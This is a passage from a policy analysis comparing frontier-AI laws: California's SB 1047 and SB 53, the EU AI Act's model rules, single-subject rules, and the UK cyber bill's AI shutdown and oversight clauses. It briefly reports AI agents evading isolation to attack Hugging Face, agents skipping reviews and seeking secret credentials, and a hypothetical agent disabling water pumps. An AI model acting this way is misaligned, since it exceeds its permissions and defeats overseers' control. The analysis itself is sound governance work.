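Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Their texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), allow a part-by-part comparison.

| Component | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
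|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety document | Written before training and published with redactions; the developer must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
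| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the framework must explain how the developer uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No duty |
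| New regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Plan for "CalCompute", if the state funds it | Plan for "CalCompute", if the state funds it |
| Severability clause | Yes | Yes |

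The CalCompute sections of the two bills are nearly identical, so they can't explain why one bill failed and the other succeeded. Each would set up a 14-member consortium to plan a cloud computing service for researchers and start-ups, preferably at the University of California. Neither section takes effect unless the legislature provides money.

Developers' duties changed much more between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have required a developer to judge whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and barred it from releasing the model if it did. The attorney general could have sued over that judgement. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the smallest the bill covered, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 mainly holds developers to the frameworks they publish, so a developer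 with a weak framework could comply as long as the framework covered the required topics.

SB 1047 lost some support as it advanced. The first Senate vote was 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final votes in August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill. CalCompute was already in the March version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes, so it wasn't a late addition that might have provoked this opposition.

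Newsom didn't mention the cluster when he explained his veto. His main objection, in Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, was to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

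Newsom's objection to size thresholds doesn't explain the different outcomes very well either. SB 53 keeps the computing threshold and adds one for revenue. Like SB 1047, it ignores where a model is used. If Newsom had rejected SB 1047 only because of its thresholds, he should have had the same objection to SB 53. A more likely explanation is that thresholds mattered less once the duties were lighter. Missing a dangerous small model or covering a harmless large one matters less when the main duty is to publish documents than when the law can prohibit a release.

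On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in AI to advise it (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill but recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It also described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary", which gave Newsom a reason to accept them despite his earlier criticism.

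Several findings at the start of SB 53 closely follow the report's principles. Bommasani and colleagues named three key instruments for increasing transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. But the corresponding finding in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations. The legislature also left the annual audit out of the bill's duties, although the experts had supported independent checks. The report's recommendations therefore don't explain every change between the bills, and the legislature may have dropped audits as a concession to developers.

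SB 53 also reached the governor by a different route. Wiener introduced it in January 2025 with only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047. The Senate passed it without the frontier transparency duties on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener added those duties, the last major part of the bill, in the Assembly after the experts reported. Amendments of 5 September put them in their final form, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Eight days later the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

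The cluster, CalCompute, may still have helped both bills through the legislature. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that wants public alternatives to the large technology companies, co-sponsored both. Its statement on the veto, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), presented the safety rules and CalCompute as the bill's two benefits. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) listed the cluster under "Innovation", which suited a governor who wanted to regulate the industry without seeming hostile to it. Including a measure that attracts supporters is useful to sponsors, but it didn't protect SB 1047's unpopular duties from a veto.

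Other conditions had changed too. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Congress had also just tried and failed to block state AI laws. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), the governor emphasized the lack of national standards and praised a provision that lets developers meet the state's incident-reporting rules by complying with equivalent federal ones. Comparing the two bills rules out the cluster as the cause of their different outcomes and makes SB 53's lighter duties the best single explanation. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the lighter duties from the effects of the experts' report or the industry's changed position, because all three changed within a year.

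### The European Union: model rules join a larger act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with no chapter on general-purpose models. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to go through checks before sale. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces this approach to EU product safety law. Classification by intended use suits a general-purpose model badly because its developer doesn't know every use customers will find for it.

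Even this broad act didn't cover everything about AI. The Commission put rules on recommendation algorithms in the Digital Services Act and rules on data sharing in the Data Governance Act. It also planned changes to product liability law. Officials had divided digital policy into several proposals before anyone asked where model rules should go.

EU laws usually need the agreement of the Council, where national governments vote, and the directly elected Parliament. Each first settles its own position. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) dates the Council's position on the AI Act to December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament's to June 2023. The Council wanted to apply some high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but leave the Commission to work out how. ChatGPT's success then made it harder to defend an act that ignored the technology behind it. Parliament went further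 than the Council and wrote duties for "foundation models" into its draft, which *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) calls the only one up to then with detailed rules on them.

The two bodies then negotiated with the Commission's help, in meetings called trilogues. By October 2023 they were moving towards a tiered system, with more duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against it, and Parliament's officials cut short a meeting on the subject because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments set out their position in a "non-paper", an informal, non-binding document. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Companies would have signed the codes, with no penalties at first.

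France, Germany and Italy argued on principle that the act should regulate uses of AI and leave "the technology as such" alone. They also had companies to protect, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. French officials hoped that Mistral, a start-up, would compete with American developers, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Emmanuel Macron's open lobbying for exemptions for open-source developers like it. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the three governments also opposed a proposal to make a code binding only on the largest providers, which were mostly American, because customers might trust European models less if they were exempt.

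France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the act with the support of one more government of any size. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking group must include at least four states and more than 35% of the population, and these three had about 47%. Parliament's negotiators refused to accept an act without binding model rules. Neither side could get the rest of the act, including the parts that nobody disputed any longer, without agreeing on the model rules.

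Both sides were short of time. Voters were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and legal editing, translation and final votes would take months. Without a deal in December 2023, the act might have had to wait for a new Parliament with different priorities. EU proposals don't automatically lapse at an election, as Canadian bills do at prorogation, but a new Parliament can decline to continue unfinished work.

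The negotiators met from 6 to 8 December 2023 and settled the model rules first. All developers of general-purpose models would have basic transparency duties, and developers of models with systemic risk would have further ones. Parliament thus kept binding rules in the act. The three governments won a large role for industry codes, since developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied. Open-source developers got exemptions from some duties, unless their models posed systemic risk. The final act also delayed the Commission's power to fine model developers until August 2026, a year after the duties began, which was similar to the penalty-free period the three governments had asked for.

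The bargain also covered the other main dispute, police use of facial recognition in public places, which Parliament wanted to ban and many governments wanted to allow. Negotiators agreed on a ban with exceptions, such as searches for victims of trafficking and for suspects in serious crimes. Having both subjects in one act made it easier to trade concessions. France and Germany held back their final approval until early February 2024, when all 27 governments endorsed the text. Parliament adopted it in March, and the act entered into force on 1 August.

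The model rules endangered the act for several weeks, but they probably survived because they were part of it. If the Commission had proposed them separately in 2023, the three governments could have looked for a fourth to help block them without losing anything else. Because the model rules were in the act, blocking them would have meant losing common EU-wide rules for AI products, or at least delaying those rules for years. This is only an inference from the voting rules and the governments' interests, as no separate proposal existed to test it.

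### Constitutions that limit a bill to one subject

Most American states forbid the kind of bargain the EU negotiators made, at least when the subjects are unrelated. About 40 state constitutions have a single-subject rule, which limits each bill to one subject, and many also require the bill's title to state that subject. The rules are meant to prevent vote trading and to make it harder to hide a measure in a long bill. The federal Constitution has no such rule, so Congress could put an AI moratorium in a tax bill.

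In principle, a single-subject rule is a stronger check than Canada's divided vote. Dividing a question lets members vote on parts of a bill separately before it passes, while a court enforcing a single-subject rule can strike down a law after the governor has signed it. But courts decide how narrowly to define a subject, and most give legislatures a lot of room.

California's constitution limits a statute to one subject, "which shall be expressed in its title". The courts apply a lenient test, asking whether a bill's provisions are reasonably germane to one another and to a common purpose. But in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the state Supreme Court found a violation in a bill that changed about 150 sections of law to carry out the budget. The state argued that the bill's subject was "fiscal affairs", and the court ruled that almost any law could fit such a heading. It applied its ruling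 only to later bills.

SB 53 would very probably meet this test. It changes the business, government and labor codes, but its title describes it as "relating to artificial intelligence", and its parts support each other. For example, the whistleblower provisions protect employees who report violations of the frontier duties. CalCompute is less closely connected, since researchers could use a public cluster whether or not developers published safety frameworks. A court could still link it to the frontier duties through the shared aim of developing AI safely, which is one of the CalCompute section's goals.

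Illinois courts have been stricter. The state constitution confines most bills to one subject, and the courts ask first whether an act has a legitimate single subject, and then whether each provision has a natural and logical connection to it. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the state Supreme Court struck down an act that let employers monitor some of their staff's phone calls, charged fuel sellers a fee to clean up leaking tanks, and required notice to communities about child sex offenders. The state had argued that all of these concerned public safety. Two years later, the court struck down several criminal justice laws for the same reason.

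In Illinois, an act that violates the single-subject rule is entirely void, even if most of its provisions are otherwise valid. A frontier law could therefore lose its reporting and audit duties because legislators added something unrelated. But in *Wirtz v. Quinn* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an act that raised taxes, legalized video gambling and changed how the state managed its lottery, because it found that all of these measures helped to pay for one public construction program.

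Neither state's rule would be likely to stop an AI bill just for being broad. Rules on frontier models, chatbots for children, AI in hiring, and research computing could all fall under "regulation of artificial intelligence". Sponsors would take a greater risk if they added a measure that affected AI companies but had little to do with AI itself. For example, a state court might see the cyber-threat law that the Great American AI Act would have extended as a separate subject. Canada's C-27 would be a closer case. Under a heading such as "personal information", a California court might accept all three parts, while an Illinois court could object that the AI act also covered harms unrelated to privacy.

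New York, the other state with a frontier law, wouldn't face these questions because its single-subject rule covers only private and local bills. Its legislature could put frontier duties in almost any statewide bill.

### Would separate bills have done better?

The outcomes in Canada, California and the EU don't show whether bundling helps in general, because there are only three cases and the legislatures differed in other ways that could have decided the results. Trudeau led a minority government that needed other parties' votes. California's Democrats had large majorities in both chambers, so the governor was the main obstacle. EU negotiators needed agreement between institutions, but no single official could veto the law.

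The selection of cases also matters. Canada, California and the EU are well known because their bills got far enough to attract attention. Many AI bills, both broad and narrow, die in a first committee without a vote. A fair estimate of the effect of bundling would have to include those bills and account for how sponsors choose what to bundle. Sponsors may bundle a measure because it is already in trouble, so bundled measures could fail more often even if bundling helped.

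The cases are more useful for testing particular claims. SB 53 shows that an unrelated benefit, such as a computing cluster, does not necessarily doom frontier duties. In Canada, the House approved the AI act in its own vote, but the act still died waiting behind the bill's privacy clauses, so a separate vote is not always enough to protect an AI measure from the rest of its bill. In the EU, opponents of model rules threatened a much larger law but failed to remove the rules.

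New York's experience supports the view that strong duties cause more trouble than the measures bundled with them. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 as a standalone bill, without a computing cluster or any other major measure attached. Like SB 1047, it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and remove the prohibition, which California's sponsors had also had to give up.

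## Can frontier oversight be added to a law about something else?

Legislators can add frontier oversight to a law on another subject, but usually only the parts that fit that subject. In October 2026 the British government put a clause on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, into a cyber security bill. The clause concerns incidents in which people lose control of an agent. It does not require the published safety frameworks or yearly audits found in American frontier laws, and those provisions would have fit awkwardly in a cyber security bill.

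### The AI bill that never came

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, repeated the aim later that month but listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. He planned a short bill that would have made companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and made the AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests frontier models, independent.

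Ministers then postponed the bill. Early in 2025 the press reported that they wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration. Meanwhile they were losing an argument about copyright. In December 2024 they had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and musicians, authors and newspapers objected.

The objectors' allies in the House of Lords tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with matters such as digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, proposed requiring AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Peers voted for versions of her amendment several times in the first half of 2025, but the government used its Commons majority to remove it each time. The Lords gave way in June, having won only a requirement that ministers publish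 reports on copyright and AI.

That month the press reported that Kyle now planned a comprehensive bill for the next session, covering both safety and copyright. Frontier rules, which had been much less contested in Parliament than copyright, would therefore have to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries. Copyright can't explain the whole delay, because ministers had postponed the short bill before they decided on the long one. Kyle also moved to another post that September.

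The next session opened in May 2026 without an AI bill. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asking ministers for their assessment of the case for a cross-sector AI bill. When peers asked about AI legislation again on 16 July, a minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and to the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Members who wanted statutory duties sooner had to find another bill to add them to.

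### What a bill's scope lets in

In the House of Commons, an amendment must fall within the scope of the bill, the range of purposes that its existing clauses serve. The long title, the sentence at the start that describes what the bill does, is a good guide to scope but does not settle it. Clerks advise on doubtful cases, and the Speaker or committee chair can refuse to call an amendment that is out of scope. In the House of Lords, an amendment must be relevant to the bill's subject. No presiding officer enforces this rule, so the House itself decides, but peers normally follow the clerks' advice.

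Ministers gain some control over amendments when they choose what to put in a bill. Kidron could use the data bill because it already covered many uses of data. A US senator would face fewer obstacles, as the moratorium in the 2025 budget bill showed.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has a much narrower scope. Its long title is to make provision "about the security and resilience of network and information systems used or relied on" in essential activities (UK Parliament, 2026). The table tests some possible amendments against that subject. The answers are estimates, since the clerks would look at the exact wording.

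| Possible amendment | Connection with the bill | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Water companies must report when an AI agent disrupts their systems | Direct | Yes |
| Ministers may shut down an AI system that is attacking the power grid | Direct, if the order protects an essential service | Probably |
| Developers must protect model weights from theft | Computer security, but perhaps of systems that no essential service uses | Doubtful |
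| Developers must test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | None, because the harm need not involve a network | Probably not |
| Developers must pay authors for training data | None | No |

Of the catastrophic risks named in California's law, a cyber security bill can deal with cyberattacks and some losses of control. It can't deal with biological weapons, which are among the main reasons for regulating frontier models.

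### The cyber bill as a host

Britain has had security rules for essential services since 2018, when the government made the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations to carry out an EU directive. Ministers lost the power to bring new sectors under the rules when Parliament repealed the European Communities Act, according to the *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The bill updates the regulations and gives ministers a new power to change them.

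The bill would extend the rules to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if they serve only their owner's business. It would also cover some companies that run other organisations' IT ("managed service providers"). Regulators could designate a supplier as "critical" if its failure would disrupt essential or digital services. A regulated organisation would have to notify its regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72.

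Ministers introduced the UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in November 2025 and, according to UK Parliament's list of its stages, carried it over into the new session in May 2026. Canada's C-27 was not carried over when its session ended. The UK bill's long passage gave members about a year to propose AI amendments, including several months after the government had plainly decided not to introduce an AI bill.

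In January, at the first Commons debate on the bill's principles, a minister defended its "tight" scope when explaining why it covered hospitals and power companies but not most other businesses (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*). That scope also made it harder to add duties for AI developers, which are suppliers to essential services but mostly don't run them.

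In committee on 5 February, Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed adding AI to the incident reports (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Organisations would have had to state whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system, even if they had prevented the damage. This modest change would have collected evidence about near misses through a reporting duty already in the bill. Eight months later the government was still promising to look at how organisations could report near misses.

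### Sobel's shutdown power

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause that went much further. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the clause as it stood on 3 June, when eleven other MPs had signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, and an independent.

Sobel's clause would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State could have used these powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, whether or not it was acting autonomously, had caused or contributed to the compromise of a network that an essential service relied on. There also had to be reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise posed a catastrophic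 risk, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The clause would also have required data centre operators to install whatever equipment an order specified, keep a secure line open to the government and take part in regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening. Ministers would have had seven days to lay their reasons before Parliament, and an operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

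Sobel fitted a shutdown power into a cyber bill by addressing it to data centres, which the bill already regulated, and by applying it only when a network was compromised. As a result, the power would probably not have reached a model running in an American data centre, even if British hospitals used it, and it would have done nothing about a model that helped someone make a pathogen. The clause defined an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it was available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not have covered an emergency caused by a model that a developer was still testing internally. The American FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict internal use as well.

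The bill left the Commons on 16 June without Sobel's clause. MPs voted on three changes that day, and his may have been one of them, but the government was winning easily. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that a demand for a strategy on Britain's reliance on foreign technology lost by 255 votes to 77.

### The Lords committee

The argument gained a concrete example in July, between the Commons vote and the Lords committee, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. The explainer links the incident to three amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI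 Security Institute.

Peers debated the bill in a Grand Committee from 1 September. Any peer may take part, but the committee holds no votes, so a single objection can stop an amendment. Peers use these sittings mainly to get ministers to explain themselves. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that some peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, much as Sobel had. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed giving the AI Security Institute powers to set standards, inspect and enforce. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience instead of many sector regulators.

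Ministers refused to extend the bill to AI developers and rejected a single regulator. According to Mondaq, some in government didn't want the bill to become an omnibus. The government nevertheless tabled 64 amendments on 24 August to set up a system for controlling risky technology suppliers. By then ministers had abolished DSIT and moved the bill to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

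Amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's goods or services if they posed a national security risk, wherever the supplier was based. The amendments don't mention AI, but ministers could use them to make a power company remove a particular AI model from its control systems. The order would bind the power company, not the model's developer, and it wouldn't cover the same model in a shop or a bank.

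The *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) argues that relying on new Acts of Parliament would be "impractical" because cyber threats change so quickly. In an urgent case, ministers could add a new organisation to the scheme before Parliament approved the regulations.

### The government's own clause

The government changed its position on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill to deal with AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control, though no British statute required them to follow this advice.

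In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, meaning the operators of essential services.

The power came a week later. Ministers tabled the AI clause on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on the 26th at report stage, when the whole House considers amendments after committee. Third reading, the last Lords stage, followed on 2 November. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the aim is to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers are to consult industry and then write the detailed rules in secondary (delegated) legislation.

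Commentators have described the clause in very different ways. Miller, in *Cyber security*, calls it a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, calls it a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller is describing the kind of event that triggers the power, while Smith is describing what officials might then do, and a clause can have a narrow trigger but give officials broad powers.

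### How far the regulations could go

The bill's general rules show how much ministers could do to a company once it came under the regime. DSIT set them out eleven months before the AI clause appeared, so they don't cover any special limits or powers that the clause may contain.

| Question | Fixed in the bill | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a "regulated person"? | Operators of essential services, certain digital and managed service providers, and critical suppliers | Others who carry on an essential activity in the UK, or whose supplies such an activity depends on, wherever they are established |
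| Which activities are essential? | They must be essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society | The list of activities |
| What must a regulated person do? | The purposes of the rules, such as reducing risks to networks | The actual requirements |
| What may inspectors do? | Anyone facing a financial penalty must have a right of appeal | Inspections, evidence-gathering, tests and interviews |
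| How large can a penalty be? | At most £17 million or 10% of a business's annual turnover, whichever is higher | The amount, up to that limit |
| Who pays for supervision? | Regulators may recover costs from those they regulate | The fees |

The penalty limit is higher for large companies. Ministers could set a maximum penalty as high as £500 million for a developer with an annual turnover of £5 billion. For a company with a turnover of £100 million, the limit would be £17 million, because 10% of its turnover would be only £10 million. California's frontier law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

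Ministers would need the affirmative procedure to add an essential activity, choose a new regulator or raise the maximum penalties towards the limit, which means both Houses must approve a draft. Some of the other security regulations would follow the negative procedure, under which they become law unless either House votes them down within a set time. Members can't amend the text under either procedure. The table shows that the bill sets the outer limits and leaves ministers to fill in most of the duties, an approach examined more widely in the debate about skeleton provisions.

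Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs. A contractor built the agent on an American developer's model, which runs on the developer's servers. The agent ignores its instructions and switches off several pumps. The water company must report the incident, and the contractor may have to as well if it counts as a managed service provider. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in July that such providers have deep access to their customers' systems. An agent can have the same access.

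The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests showed, so investigators would want its records. But it would have a continuing duty under the bill only if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier or ministers named it in regulations. Either is possible, because the bill doesn't require a supplier to be British. Under California's law, the developer of a frontier model would itself have to report a critical safety incident, whatever kind of customer was using the model.

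Smith argues that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could also become a critical supplier. That is harder to support under the definition DSIT gave in 2025. A critical supplier must depend on its own networks to provide the goods or services, and problems with those networks must be able to disrupt the customer. Once the water company has downloaded a model, the developer's servers could fail without affecting the company's pumps. Ministers might still reach that developer through their separate power to name suppliers.

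### Objections to the clause

Smith's main complaint was that Parliament had too little time to examine the clause. Ministers tabled it at the last stage where the Lords could properly change it, months after MPs had finished their line-by-line scrutiny of the bill, and she expected a single day's debate to be the only real chance to examine it. That was too pessimistic, because MPs also debated the clause when the bill returned to the Commons. But Commons debates on Lords amendments are usually short, and MPs could not take evidence on the clause in committee.

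The government answered that the detail would come later. The Cabinet Office had promised to work it through with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry it out. Consultation on regulations is useful, but it starts after Parliament has granted the power to make them. Lord Clement-Jones had proposed in committee that ministers hold an open consultation, normally of at least eight weeks, before using the bill's main powers. The Lords approved the AI clause seven days after it was published.

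Critics also disagreed about whether the clause covers too much or too little. In the Commons, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would catch, and by Miller's account the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Miller objects that a company that deploys an agent and never watches it might escape a clause about lost oversight because it had no oversight to lose, although such a company most needs the rule. He adds that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. His firm, HelmGuard, has found its own agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secret credentials from its live systems. Miller works in AI security and recommends monitoring agents continuously, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the gap in the wording exists regardless.

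Another difficulty is that Britain, according to Smith, has no company that builds general models at the frontier and depends on American and Chinese companies. She fears that developers will withhold models from a market that regulates them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The British delays predate the clause, so they can't show whether it would cause more, but they suggest that some developers already give Britain lower priority.

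Narayan drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. In the speech that IT Pro reported, he argued that if the state can't control the technologies the country relies on, neither can the people it represents. His argument supports having some power over foreign suppliers, but it doesn't settle whether that power should begin only after an incident or whether a cyber security regulator should hold it.

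Polo complained that developers had no obligations, and Smith complained that ministers would have sweeping power over them. These complaints can both hold. Polo was speaking before the government published the clause, but her complaint still partly applies, because a power to make regulations puts no duty on a developer until ministers use it. Developers could spend years with nothing to comply with, and then face heavy duties that Parliament could only accept or reject.

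### What the two Lords committees examined

Two Lords committees check bills for problems of this kind. The Constitution Committee looks at how they affect the constitution, and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee looks at whether they give ministers too much power to make law. Both reported on the cyber bill about three months before ministers tabled the AI clause, so neither report could deal with it. The Constitution Committee's *3rd Report* (2026) came out on 1 July and the Delegated Powers Committee's *7th Report* (2026) on 21 July.

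The Delegated Powers Committee's recommendations led Lord Clement-Jones to propose amendments in September that would have deleted two Henry VIII powers, according to his notes in the House of Lords amendment list. One would let ministers change the rules for consulting on a code of practice and for putting it before Parliament. The other would let them change what they must cover in their regular reports on how the law is working.

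These powers are minor compared with the power to decide who is regulated, but they are relevant to it. A code of practice would set out how companies can comply with the security regulations, and reports to Parliament would assess whether the regulations worked. If ministers used the regime for AI, members would rely on both to find out what they had agreed to. DSIT had defended its main powers by saying that new threats appear faster than Parliament can pass Acts, and cited a 2024 ransomware attack on an NHS supplier that led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. This is a strong argument for letting ministers add a newly essential service to the list, but a weaker one for letting them change how they consult, because a new attack doesn't make that change urgent.

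### Where this leaves frontier oversight in Britain

The bill returned to the Commons after the Lords finished with it. Both Houses must agree on the same text before it can receive royal assent and become an Act. Around the start of December, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming". Even after royal assent, ministers would have to bring most of its provisions into force by regulations, and then write the rules on AI.

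The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has been asking for much more than the bill provides. Describing principles for an international agreement, he told a committee of senior MPs that developers should report incidents quickly, be open about risks, and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. The cyber bill could support some of the incident reporting in the UK, but only where an essential service or one of its suppliers is involved.

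In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Lord Birt's proposal, by contrast, would have put one body in charge of cyber security and covered AI developers only if they supplied a regulated service. A comprehensive bill could include safety frameworks, audits and tests for biological risk. It could also cover copyright, which would give Kidron's supporters in the Lords good reason to bring their amendment back.

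## How much should the statute fix, and how much should regulators decide?

A statute should fix the matters legislators don't trust regulators to decide, and leave to regulators the details that will change faster than the legislature can amend them. This advice is hard to follow in frontier-model laws because the same provision can fit both descriptions. A computing threshold, for example, can go out of date within two years, but it also determines which companies the law covers.

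### When delegation pays

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), and John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), study this choice with similar models. In the simplest version, a legislature chooses a policy, and the outcome is that policy plus a shock that nobody could foresee at the time of the vote. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R. For a frontier law, the outcome might be how strict oversight turns out to be relative to the danger, and the shock might be how dangerous the next models are.

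The legislature wants an outcome of 0. Its loss is the square of the distance from 0, so an outcome twice as far away is four times as bad. The regulator sees the shock before it acts, but it wants an outcome of a instead of 0.

If the legislature writes a fixed rule, its best choice is a policy of 0, the middle of the range. The outcome then equals the shock, so the average loss is the average squared shock, *R*²/3. If the legislature delegates, the regulator sets the policy to *a* minus the shock. This cancels the shock, so the outcome is always *a* and the loss is *a*². Delegation is therefore better when *a*² is less than *R*²/3, that is, when the distance between the two goals is less than *R*/√3.

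With R = 3, the legislature's average loss under a fixed rule is 3. If it delegates, its loss is 1 when the regulator's goal is 1 away from its own, and 4 when the regulator's goal is 2 away. Delegation is better up to a distance of about 1.73.

The legislature can do better than fixing the policy itself or leaving it entirely to the regulator if it delegates within a limit. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) analyzes this arrangement. Suppose the regulator's goal is 1 stricter than the legislature's, and the statute forbids any policy above 2. The limit only matters when the shock is below −1, which happens a third of the time. The outcome then falls between −1 and 1, for an average loss of 1/3. Otherwise the loss is still 1, so the overall average is 0.78. The best limit in this model is R − a, the largest possible shock minus the gap between the two goals, which is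 2 here.

| Distance between the two goals (R = 3) | Fixed rule | Full delegation | Delegation with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1.73 | 3 | 3 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.22 |
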